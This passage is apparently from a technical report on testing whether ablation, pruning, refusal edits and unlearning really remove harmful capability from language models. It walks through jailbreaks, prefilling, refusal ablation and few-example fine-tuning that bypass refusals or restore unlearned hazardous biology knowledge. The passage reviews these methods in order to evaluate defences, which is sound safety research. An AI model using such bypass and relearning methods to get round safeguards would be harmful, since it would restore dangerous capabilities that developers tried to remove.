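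With 50 test prompts, chance alone can move these rates considerably. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty for a proportion p̂ from n trials:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

On the general set, the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.89 for the ablation and from 0.19 to 0.44 for the random token, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. On the hacking set, the intervals overlap, running from 0.35 to 0.61 for the ablation and from 0.17 to 0.42 for the random token.

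Two methods may perform differently even if their intervals overlap. Refusal rates of 0.48 and 0.28 correspond to 24 and 14 refusals in 50 prompts. A standard test for two independent proportions gives a p-value of about 0.04, and Fisher's exact test gives about 0.06, so the difference is borderline at the 5% significance level. An experiment with independent samples would need about 90 prompts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at that level.

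If both methods ran on the same 50 prompts, as seems likely, a paired test would be more appropriate, because it uses only the prompts where the methods gave different results. If the ablation produced refusals on the same 14 prompts as the random token and on 10 more, the p-value would be about 0.002. If the ablation's 24 refusals and the random token's 14 were all on different prompts, it would be about 0.14. The totals are the same in both cases, so researchers should publish the result for each prompt.

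None of these calculations measures how well the result generalizes to new requests. The published examples from the hacking set all ask, in slightly different words, for a plan to break into a government archive and steal sensitive information. Fifty rewordings of one request provide less information about hacking requests in general than 50 different requests would, so the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals suggest.

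A random token is also a weak control. Mehrbod and colleagues note that the ablated model often repeated tokens and almost always collapsed to the same output. If its first token was usually "I", the ablation did much the same as inserting "I" at the start of every answer, which tends to lead to "I cannot". Inserting "I" every time would therefore be a better control. If it produced as many refusals, ablating the circuit would have no practical advantage, and the ablation might also make the model refuse harmless requests. Mehrbod and colleagues list the lack of tests on other tasks as a limitation.

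The intact model generated everything after the first token, so the experiment cannot show whether the ablation reduced harmful capability. The result supports the weakest of the five claims, that the defence stops a particular attack, but only for suffixes that nobody had re-optimised against the defence.

### What the judge counts as success

The choice of judge can change the attack success rate (ASR) as much as the defence does. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and judged the answers in three ways. A keyword judge counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each answer a risk score. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, scored each answer using the StrongREJECT instructions, and scores above 0.5 counted as successes.

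For an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the ASR was 96.0% under the keyword judge, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the StrongREJECT judge. In many cases the target model had only translated the request back into English. For an attack that wraps the request in nested science-fiction stories, the ASR was 0% under the classifier but 37.3% under the StrongREJECT judge. One judge's figures therefore cannot be converted into another's by assuming that one is always stricter.

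Ablation makes this problem worse because damaged models tend to produce degenerate or off-topic text. In Orgad and colleagues' many-shot tests, a keyword judge counted such answers from the pruned models as successful jailbreaks because they contained no refusal. The prompt was also full of harmful exchanges, which a damaged model might repeat without answering the new request. Llama-Guard-3, a model that checks text for harmful content, could flag the repeated text as harmful even though it gave the attacker nothing new. Orgad and colleagues relied on StrongREJECT because it also measures whether the answer is specific and relevant to the request.

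Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors bias a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. For a single attempt per request, the expected result is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose an ablation lowers the true success rate α from 0.60 to 0.10, and a keyword judge accepts every true success. The judge also wrongly accepts 5% of failures on the intact model and 60% on the ablated model, which often writes gibberish. The measured ASR is then 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.62 before the ablation and 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.64 after it, so it barely changes despite the large drop in true successes.

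The error can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If an ablated model adds "I cannot recommend this" before giving full instructions, a keyword judge will count the answer as a refusal. With α at 0.60 and FPR at 0.05 for both models, a fall in TPR from 0.95 to 0.50 lowers the measured ASR from 59% to 32%.

To correct for this, researchers can label a sample of answers from each model by hand, estimate both error rates and solve the equation for α:

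α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Validating the judge on the intact model isn't enough, because an ablation can change the kinds of answers the judge has to score. Sampling several answers per request also makes a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed answers, it will accept at least one of 100 independent failures about 87% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues tested 100 answers per request, the keyword judge counted every request as a success, partly because some incoherent answers contained words from the request.

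Turning a graded score into a yes or no also loses information. Under the StrongREJECT rule, an answer rated 5 for specificity and 5 for how convincing it is scores 1, and one rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625. If only scores above 0.5 count as successes, an ablation that lowered every answer from 1 to 0.625 would leave the ASR at 100%. A further drop to 3 and 3 would lower each score only to 0.5, but it would reduce the ASR to zero. Reporting the average score together with the refusal rate avoids this problem.

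StrongREJECT also has limits, partly because several judges go by that name. Orgad and colleagues used an automated classifier, while Nguyen and colleagues gave the written instructions to a different model and caution that earlier checks of the original judge's accuracy do not apply to their version. The score also reflects whether an answer is specific and convincing, not whether it is correct, so a detailed but wrong recipe for a poison could score highly.

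### The jailbreak tax

Judging whether harmful instructions are correct takes expertise that most evaluators lack. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions in mathematics or biology, jailbroke them and checked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy lost:

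tax = (accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the jailbroken model) / accuracy of the original model

The jailbroken model's accuracy is calculated only on the questions it answered, so refusals do not affect it. This accuracy corresponds to the quality factor in the harmfulness score, but it is measured against correct answers instead of a judge's opinion.

The tax varied greatly between attacks. The 70-billion-parameter model normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request had a tax of 91%, which implies an accuracy of about 8%. Adding an instruction that cancelled the order to refuse did not reduce accuracy, and many-shot prompts reduced it only a little. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack got past refusals and how much it reduced accuracy.

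A jailbreak that greatly lowers the quality of a model's answers is poorly suited to an ablation study. If the jailbreak alone lowers the intact model's answer quality from 0.8 to 0.07, even an ablation that destroyed the capability could lower it by only another 0.07.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models lose less capability when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found similar losses in Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with harmless biology and science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The paper advises developers not to rely on jailbreaks degrading a frontier model's answers when they argue that the model is safe.

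The studies differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study hid the question in a cipher, and stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones couldn't. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result. They calculated accuracy over all questions, including those the model failed to answer. Their results concern closed models and may not carry over to the smaller open models in most ablation studies.

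The finding about ciphers suggests that an ablation in those studies might weaken a model slightly, leaving it able to answer plain questions but unable to cope with a complicated jailbreak. Its harmful answers would then get worse under that jailbreak for a reason unrelated to harmful knowledge. Evaluators can check for this by wrapping harmless questions with known answers in the same jailbreak and giving them to both the intact and the ablated model. Suppose both models answer 90% of the plain questions correctly, but under the jailbreak the intact model gets 80% right and the ablated one 45%. Poor harmful answers from the ablated model under that jailbreak would be weak evidence of lost harmful capability, and the evaluator should repeat the test with an attack that barely lowers either model's accuracy on the harmless questions.

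## Testing whether the model can still produce harmful content when it does not refuse

In a refusal-disabled test, the evaluator applies the same bypass to the original model and the ablated one, then compares their harmfulness scores. If the scores match, the ablation did not reduce harmful capability, and any protection it gave came from refusals. If the ablated model scores much lower, it has lost some of its ability to produce harmful content, at least under that bypass.

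Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models pruned with B-TAP, in a paper first titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. On this test, the pruning worked well in some models and mostly failed in others, even where their ordinary jailbreak results were similar.

### Setting up the comparison

The full comparison needs four scores, one for each model with refusals available and one for each with refusals disabled. Let c and q be the compliance rate and answer quality of the original model, and c′ and q′ those of the ablated model. With refusals available, the share of the harmfulness score that survives the ablation is

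H′/H = (c′/c) × (q′/q)

If disabling refusals makes both models comply every time without changing the quality of their answers, the same ratio is q′/q. Dividing the first result by this one gives c′/c, the part of the fall that comes from added refusals.

Some methods bypass refusals by changing the prompt or prefilling the start of the answer, while others remove the weights or internal signals that produce refusals. Souly and colleagues found that the first kind can lower the quality of the model's answers. Pruning away refusals seems to do less damage. When Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B this way, using two different methods, accuracy on TriviaQA quiz questions fell by at most five percentage points.

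Prefilling often fails to disable refusals, because a model can comply for a few words and then refuse. On validation requests, the unpruned Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.17 under prefilling, and a keyword detector flagged 87% of its answers as refusals or warnings. When Orgad and colleagues also removed its refusal weights, the score rose to 0.64. A researcher who used prefilling alone would have concluded that the model had little harmful capability even before pruning.

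Evaluators should therefore report how often each model still refuses with the bypass in place. This matters most for the ablated model, which may refuse in new ways that a bypass fitted to the original does not prevent. Orgad and colleagues tested pruned models after also removing their refusal weights and supplying the opening words of the answers. Among the answers they print, one from Llama still called the subject unsafe, another from Llama looped on a garbled statement about not giving the information, and two from Qwen repeated a single letter. All four would score near zero, but the Llama answers look at least partly like leftover refusals. Refitting the bypass to the ablated model would make the result easier to interpret.

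The grade should cover only the model's continuation, because a prefilled opening can contain useful information that the model did not write. The grading instructions can also bias the score. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, which Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, the grader should err towards higher ratings when unsure. This bias is cautious when the claim is that a capability has gone, but it can hide a modest loss, since a grader unsure between 4 and 5 will give 5 to both the original and modified models.

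### Which training stages make the difference

In their main experiments, Orgad and colleagues used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They tried eight attacks, including prefilling, refusal ablation, fine-tuning, and the suffix, translation, Base64 and many-shot attacks covered above. To test the models with refusal disabled, they combined refusal ablation with prefilling.

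To test whether safety training also affects how cleanly harmful output can be pruned, they added Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and several checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B saved at successive stages of training. These stages were, in order, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained the model to imitate example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained it to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning (RL).

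For each model, they tried many pruning strengths and reported the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than a set limit. The table uses a limit of 0.10, or ten percentage points. The scores after pruning are calculated from the reported percentages. The last column gives the share of answers that the keyword detector flagged under prefilling.

| Model | Harmfulness, refusal available (prefilling) | Harmfulness, refusal disabled | Flagged as refusal or warning |
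|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.70 → 0.07 (−90.4%) | 0.66 → 0.40 (−39.7%) | 40% → 82% |
| OLMo-3-7B after SFT | 0.59 → 0.10 (−82.4%) | 0.60 → 0.37 (−38.5%) | 46% → 96% |
| OLMo-3-7B after DPO | 0.28 → 0.01 (−98.0%) | 0.64 → 0.04 (−94.1%) | 79% → 99% |
| OLMo-3-7B after RL | 0.45 → 0.00 (−99.1%) | 0.62 → 0.03 (−95.6%) | 87% → 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.58 → 0.03 (−94.9%) | 0.79 → 0.02 (−97.0%) | 35% → 60% |
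| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.17 → 0.01 (−96.3%) | 0.64 → 0.02 (−96.6%) | 87% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.21 → 0.01 (−94.0%) | 0.66 → 0.05 (−91.8%) | 87% → 88% |

Pruning appears to work on every model when the models can refuse, but once refusals are disabled, Mistral and the SFT version of OLMo keep about 60% of their original scores. The other models keep less than 10%.

The ratios from the start of the section suggest why. In OLMo after SFT, pruning leaves 17.6% of the score with refusals available and 61.5% with refusals disabled, so the compliance ratio is about 0.176/0.615, or 0.29. By this rough estimate, pruning cut compliance by about 71% and answer quality by only 38.5%. For Mistral, the figures are about 84% and 40%. In both models, most of the apparent protection came from added refusal, which fits the steep rise in flagged answers.

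For OLMo after DPO, the same calculation gives a 66% fall in willingness and a 94% fall in quality. Pruning added refusals here too, but the score would have collapsed without them. In Llama, the loss of quality is large enough to account for the whole reduction. (Dividing the two ratios for Llama would suggest that it became more willing, but both scores after pruning are so close to zero that the quotient means little.)

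This split is only approximate. Orgad and colleagues report the best result within the accuracy limit for each condition, so two figures in the same row may come from different pruning strengths. The flagged answers also can't all be counted as true refusals. The unpruned SFT model has an average score of 0.59, with 46% of its answers flagged. If every flagged answer had scored zero, the average could not have exceeded 0.54, so some flagged answers must have contained harmful content along with a warning.

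Orgad and colleagues conclude that training separates harmful output from other abilities in two stages. Early safety training adds a gate that controls whether the model answers, and pruning at this stage mostly makes the gate stricter. Later training, possibly DPO, concentrates the weights that produce harmful answers into a small set, which pruning can then remove. They add that establishing what drives the change would take a more controlled experiment. The OLMo checkpoints come from one training sequence, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in data and total training as well as method.

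### How much accuracy the comparison gives up

The contrast between OLMo's stages depends on how much damage the pruning may do. Ten percentage points is about 14% of Llama's original TriviaQA accuracy of 0.69, but 23% of the 0.44 that OLMo scores after DPO. In the first version of their paper, Orgad and colleagues set the limit as a share of each model's own accuracy, and the refusal-disabled results looked different:

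| Model | Reduction, at most 10% of accuracy lost | Reduction, at most 20% lost |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B after SFT | 29.2% | 40.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B after DPO | 36.6% | 94.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B after RL | 29.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.0% | 97.0% |

At the stricter limit, the reductions for the three versions of OLMo are almost the same. The DPO version has an advantage only if pruning may cut its accuracy by slightly more than a tenth. A limit of five percentage points, about 11% of its accuracy, is enough to allow a reduction of 83.1%. Llama and both Qwen models reach reductions above 90% within the stricter limit, so the case that pruning does more than add refusals is stronger for them than for OLMo.

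General damage alone probably doesn't explain the OLMo result at the looser limit. In Orgad and colleagues' factual-recall control, harmful output fell roughly in line with accuracy. If OLMo followed that pattern, a 23% loss of accuracy would come with a similar drop in harmfulness, far smaller than the 94% drop observed. But TriviaQA measures only one skill, and the control did not include OLMo.

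### Comparisons that leave refusals on

Orgad and colleagues also compared chat models with the pretrained models they were built from, using prefilling alone. At a limit of ten percentage points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 94.9% in the chat version of Llama, 57.2% in pretrained Llama, and only 18.3% in pretrained Mistral. This is consistent with the idea that safety training makes harmful output easier to separate.

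The pretrained Qwen models fit this pattern less clearly. Pruning lowered their scores by 97.2% and 95.1%, as much as in the chat versions. But they already refused often for models without chat training, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data included examples of safe behaviour. Pruning also raised the share of answers flagged as refusals from 48% to 83% in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 40% to 88% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Orgad and colleagues did not run the refusal-disabled test on pretrained models, so the drop in Qwen's scores could come mostly from added refusals, as it did in OLMo after SFT.

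Across models and accuracy limits, larger reductions under prefilling tended to go with larger increases in refusal. The correlation was 0.656, which would account for about 43% of the variation in a simple linear model. The data points are not independent, because each model appears at several limits, but the pattern is a good reason to distrust prefilling results that lack matching results with refusal disabled.

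Their comparison of model sizes has the same limitation. Pruning could not separate harmful output from general ability in a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. It worked with a considerable loss of general ability at 7 billion, and worked best at 14 and 32 billion. This experiment also used prefilling, so it can't show how much of the trend comes from larger models having stronger refusals for pruning to amplify.

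### Results on new requests

The reductions in the tables come from the requests that Orgad and colleagues used for validation, and each is the best result from a range of pruning strengths. Both choices make pruning look more effective. If it still fails on a model, as it does on Mistral, that is strong evidence against separability, but a success needs checking on requests that weren't used to choose the pruning strength.

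Orgad and colleagues also tested the model on 150 requests from HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests, covering adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. With refusals disabled, Llama's score fell from 0.67 before pruning to 0.35 after it. That is a 48% drop, compared with 97% on the validation requests.

Pruned Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 for harmfulness and pruned Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.46. The same models scored 0.67 and 0.66 with only their refusal weights removed. Harmfulness was therefore about 81% lower in the smaller pruned model and 30% lower in the larger one, although the comparison is rough because the pruned models also faced prefilling. Chance is unlikely to explain even the smaller drop, since each score has a standard error of about 0.05.

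The gap between the two sets of requests probably has several causes. The pruning scores and the validation requests both came from AdvBench, so the pruning may fit the kinds of request in that dataset. The pruning strengths may also differ between the experiments. Whatever the causes, the claim that a model cannot produce harmful content when it doesn't refuse has reasonable support for Qwen2.5-14B and much weaker support for the other models. As measured by StrongREJECT, pruned Llama's answers are still about half as useful to an attacker as the intact model's.

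The many-shot attack also showed that Llama kept some harmful capability after pruning, since pruning brought no measurable benefit with 16 examples in the prompt. The examples may make up for the removed weights by demonstrating how to write a harmful answer, but Orgad and colleagues did not test this. An ablated model that scores low under one bypass may therefore still be capable of more, so evaluators should report the highest score that any bypass achieves.

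### Where the pruned weights sit

If the pruned weights held knowledge of particular subjects, weights chosen for one kind of harm should matter little for another. Orgad and colleagues found the opposite. They scored weights using requests from one category, leaving out any that overlapped with the category they planned to test. Pruning for malware, for example, substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Knowledge of computer code has little to do with hate speech, so the weights seem to support a step that many kinds of harmful answer share. (A general increase in refusals would spread across categories in the same way, so this argument depends on results with refusals disabled.)

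Orgad and colleagues also tested whether that step happens at one point in the model. They pruned only the selected weights within a run of consecutive layers, and looked for the shortest run that matched the effect of pruning all the selected weights. For comparison, they did the same with the weights responsible for refusals. Five to seven layers, between 11% and 16% of each model, were enough to remove refusals. Removing harmful answers took 16 of the 32 layers in Llama, and in the Qwen models half the layers were not enough.

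The Qwen2.5-14B scores, all with refusals disabled, show how the effects combine:

| Selected weights pruned in Qwen2.5-14B | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| First half of the layers | 0.70 |
| Second half of the layers | 0.63 |
| Best run of 24 consecutive layers | 0.36 |
| All 48 layers | 0.13 |

Pruning either half of the model alone left the score close to the unpruned level, but pruning both halves removed most of it. Backup pathways could explain this result, since each half could compensate for damage to the other. Another possible explanation is that the model tolerates a certain amount of damage and then fails abruptly. In either case, someone who ablates a circuit in a few layers could find harmful capability almost intact when they test the model with refusal disabled.

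### Producing harmful content and recognising it

To test whether producing harmful content is distinct from knowing about it, Orgad and colleagues gave pruned models harmful requests with different instructions. In the detection task, the model had to say whether a request was harmful, and was also given harmless counterparts. In the explanation task, it had to analyse why the request was harmful, and another model graded the analysis from 1 to 5 for coverage, accuracy and clarity.

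Pruning made the models refuse many of these questions as well, so Orgad and colleagues supplied the opening words of an answer. The last two rows of the table show how often the models refused without those words.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of generated answers | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
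| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Explanation requests refused | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |
| Detection requests refused | 2% → 18% | 0% → 91% |

Without prefilling, pruning would have seemed to destroy the model's ability to explain harm. Prefilling bypassed the refusals and showed that the model had kept most of this ability but had become stricter about refusing. The same reasoning applies to harmful answers, except that explaining harm is an ability the developer would want to keep.

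Orgad and colleagues describe detection and explanation as largely intact, which is fair compared with the collapse in harmful answers, but the losses are not trivial. Pruned Llama classified nearly a third of the harmless requests as harmful, and Qwen's explanation score fell by 1.1 points on a scale with a 4-point range.

They also found a similar separation in the other direction. When they pruned refusals instead, the models readily answered harmful requests, but their explanations became worse. One pruned version of Qwen claimed that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. The sets of weights for different abilities also barely overlapped. For any two sets, the number of weights in both was less than 3.3% of the number in either.

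These results are evidence against any claim that pruning erased the model's knowledge of harmful subjects, but they do not show that detailed knowledge survived. Explaining why a request for a poison recipe is dangerous requires much less knowledge of chemistry than writing the recipe, and a model can often recognise a harmful request from a few words. A stricter test would compare the pruned and intact models' accuracy on harmless questions about the facts the recipe depends on.

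Orgad and colleagues present the pruning as a way to study how models work, not as a defence ready for deployment. Their many-shot results support that caution, as do two other findings: fine-tuning partly restored harmful output, and pruning made models more reluctant to answer harmless financial questions.

### Added refusal described as removal

Some papers describe harmful behavior as removed when their only evidence is that the model refuses. In *C-∆⊖ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) edit a small part of a model so that the model refuses chosen kinds of request. The title and most of the text accurately describe the aim as selective refusal, but one caption describes an edited model's refusal to give a legal opinion as "effective harmful behavior removal".

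The method starts by finding a circuit that influences whether the model refuses, within the matrices that produce each MLP layer's output. It then trains two copies of the model, changing only weights in that circuit, which typically make up less than 5% of the total. One copy, θ⁺, learns to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. The other, θ⁻, learns to begin them with words of compliance. The edited model is

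θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original model and α sets the strength of the edit. The training covers only these stock openings, so neither copy practises writing harmful content or learns to write it badly. The edit is therefore likely to change how an answer begins, and there is no particular reason to expect it to impair the rest.

Kasliwal and colleagues tested six models on five categories of harm. In Gemma-3-4B, an edit aimed at crime raised refusals of harmful requests from 34.8% to 88.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 59.6% to 59.1%. The same edit raised refusals from 62.7% to 86.4% on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests, which suggests that the effect extends beyond the requests used in training. These are good results for a method that adds refusals, but the edits worked less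 well on some subjects. In the same model, an edit aimed at legal advice raised refusals in that category from 1.0% to 24.4%.

None of these tests measures what the edited model can write once it complies. Kasliwal and colleagues did not use jailbreaks or test the model with refusal disabled, and they caution that the gains may not hold against new jailbreaks or prompts adapted to the defence. Their scores are what one would expect from the hypothetical defence A at the start of this report, which refused more often but kept all of its harmful capability.

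Their control experiment also suggests that the edited weights are a convenient place to train refusals, rather than the source of harmful behaviour. They repeated the edit on the components that their localisation method ranked lowest. For crime, Gemma-3-4B then refused 91.0% of harmful requests, slightly more than with the chosen circuit, and Llama-3.2-3B refused 91.2%, compared with 80.4% with the chosen circuit. Editing the low-ranked components led to many more refusals of harmless requests, so the choice of circuit did make the edit more selective. In the other four categories, editing the low-ranked components raised Gemma's refusals of harmful requests to between 82.0% and 89.2%, more than with the chosen circuit in every category except sexual content. In Llama, editing the low-ranked components was much less effective than editing the chosen circuit in all four.

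To justify the word "removal", Kasliwal and colleagues would need to show that, with refusal disabled, the edited Gemma gives clearly less useful answers about crime than the original but equally good answers to harmless questions of similar difficulty.

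## Testing whether retraining brings the capability back

A model that can't write harmful content even with its refusals switched off may regain the ability after a few training steps. An ablation might disable one part of what the model needs to write that content and leave the rest, including its knowledge of the relevant facts, intact. A relearning test measures how much of the ability brief fine-tuning restores.

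### Running the test

How to interpret a recovery depends on the training data. Harmful requests with full answers make the strongest attack, but if those answers contain a recipe that the model later writes out, the model may have learned it from them. Harmless text from a neighbouring subject, such as general biology for a model that has lost dangerous biology, contains few of the missing facts, and unrelated text, such as encyclopedia articles, contains almost none. If a capability returns after training on either kind of text, most of it must have been in the weights before retraining.

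The evaluator then varies the number of examples, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. One failed run is weak evidence that the capability is gone, because an attacker can try many settings and keep the best. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran nine fine-tuning attacks on models that had supposedly lost hazardous biology knowledge. They trained on 64 or 400 texts of hazardous biology, harmless biology or Wikipedia, for between 1 and 50 steps, which is far less training than a model gets in pretraining. Some runs updated every weight, and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

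After each run, the evaluator tests the model on requests that the training data did not cover, using the same bypass and judge as before. The intact model gets the same fine-tuning and test, and its score is the ceiling, because fine-tuning itself can make a model better or worse at the task.

### A model that never had the capability

Suppose an ablated model has a harmfulness score of 0.05 before fine-tuning and 0.70 after it. That looks like a recovery, but a model that had never seen the harmful material might also have reached 0.65 with the same training. The evaluator therefore needs a third model, and can place the ablated one between the other two:

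R = (A_ablated − A_never) / (A_intact − A_never)

Each A is a score after the same retraining. R is the ablated model's lead over a model that never had the capability, divided by the intact model's lead over that same model. If the ablated model scores 0.70, the intact model 0.80, and the model that never had the capability 0.65, R is 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33, and the training examples supplied most of what the ablated model can do. If the model that never had the capability scores only 0.30, R is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80, and most of the capability had survived the ablation.

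*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) calls the lack of such a baseline the main problem with relearning tests. An evaluator can't tell from the number of retraining steps or examples alone whether the information was hidden or removed.

The comparison model is hard to obtain because pretraining a second model without the harmful material costs about as much as pretraining the first. Some developers plan for this by filtering the data from the start. A cheaper option is to train a model on invented facts, which no other model has learned, and then try to remove them. An evaluator can also choose test questions whose answers cannot be inferred from the retraining data. A model that never learned the answers should score no better than chance, so chance can stand in for A_never.

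A developer who serves a closed model may not need it to pass this test, since users who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune it. The result would still matter if the developer sold fine-tuning as a service or someone stole the weights. A developer who releases the weights has to assume that someone will try to retrain the capability more persistently than the evaluator did.

### Thirty harmful examples

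Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models and the unpruned originals on 30 harmful examples, then tested them on requests from HEx-PHI. Much of the harmful output came back. They describe generation as largely restored in the main text and partially restored in the appendix, and which description fits depends partly on the judge used to score the outputs.

Reading the answers showed that StrongREJECT often overrated them. When asked to develop a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama produced a full technical specification, which scored 0.95. The pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description, yet scored 0.81. When asked for a poem about the positive side of the Nazi genocide, the unpruned model complied and scored 0.36, while the pruned one wrote a condemnation and scored 0.47. Other answers from pruned models stopped before describing any method,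 or pointed the user to something harmless such as a published novel.

They therefore had a larger model, Cohere's Command-A, rate from 1 to 10 how useful each continuation would be to a malicious user, beyond the words they had prefilled. The unpruned models had a median rating of 9 in all three cases. The pruned models had lower ratings, with a larger share between 1 and 4, which were given to answers that had the form of harmful content but little usable substance.

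Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning disrupts how a model produces harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them. The small number of retraining examples supports this, because thirty answers cannot contain the details of every answer in the test set. A retrained model that gives specific, correct details must therefore have had most of them already. The argument is weaker for requests that need little specialised knowledge, since any fluent model can, for example, describe software for posting fake reviews once it is retrained to comply.

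The empty answers are harder to interpret. Pruning may have destroyed some of the content, or 30 examples may have been enough to restore the format of a harmful answer but not the substance. Repeating the test with 100 and 1,000 examples would help to distinguish these explanations, because lost facts should stay lost for requests that the new examples don't cover. An attacker could easily gather 30 examples, and recovery from so few suggests that pruning suppressed the capability rather than removing it. But the experiment didn't include a model that never had the capability, so it can't show how much of the recovered ability came from the examples themselves.

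### WMDP and RMU

Better-controlled relearning tests come from research on unlearning, which means training a model to lose chosen knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both a standard test of unlearning and a method for doing it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the test has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity, and a third set on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Evaluators usually count the option letter the model rates most probable as its answer, so they get an answer even from a model that would refuse to give one.

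The method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It needs a forget set, such as papers on enhancing pathogens, and a retain set of text whose content the model should keep. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, training pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random vector and holds those on the retain set near their original values. In simplified form, it minimises the average of

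‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

h is the activation at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀ is the same layer's activation in the frozen original. x_f is an input from the forget set, and x_r is an input from the retain set. u is a random direction of length 1, chosen before training starts, and c sets how far along u the activations should go. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later variant that adjusts c to the size of the original activations. α sets how strongly training preserves the original activations on ordinary text.

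After this training, a question about a pathogen produces activations close to noise in the chosen layer. Later layers can't use them, and the model often writes gibberish. RMU deletes no component, but its effect resembles that of an ablation that blocks a path through the model, and it is similarly unclear whether the facts are still there.

### Recovery from harmless text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They also trained two other versions, one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that treats hazardous answers as examples to avoid, and one with DPO to refuse questions on the same subjects. The refusal-trained model is a control, because this kind of training is known to leave knowledge in place.

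They then fine-tuned each version on a handful of texts. The original model answers 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of the lost accuracy that fine-tuning on ten harmless examples restored.

| Version | No retraining | 5 examples from forget set | 10 examples from retain set | Loss regained with the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
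| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 80% |

A model cannot learn the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous material from ten texts that exclude it, so the knowledge was still in the weights. The RMU model regained more of its hazardous capability than the refusal-trained model did. The NPO model regained the least, although NPO had also lowered its score on MMLU, the general exam, by six percentage points, compared with one point for RMU. With 1,000 texts from the retain set, all three models recovered fully.

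Łucki and colleagues could also undo much of RMU without any training. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models to find a direction at each layer that carried the effect of unlearning. Removing these directions as the model ran raised accuracy to 64.7%. Pruning 0.9% of the weights instead raised it to 54.0%, so in this case ablation restored a dangerous capability.

These results are from 2024 and cover one small model, so they can't show how newer methods would do. Other methods besides RMU had this weakness too. Łucki and colleagues report that an early version of Che and colleagues' study found eight removal methods vulnerable to attack to varying degrees.

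Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't measure much of what an attacker needs. Łucki and colleagues searched for strings to put before a question, and the strings that restored the most accuracy did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. Other strings made the model fluent, but its answers were often confident and wrong. A relearning test that uses only WMDP could show a recovery in a model that still can't write instructions. One that uses only a judge of style could produce the opposite error, as StrongREJECT did with the pruned models.

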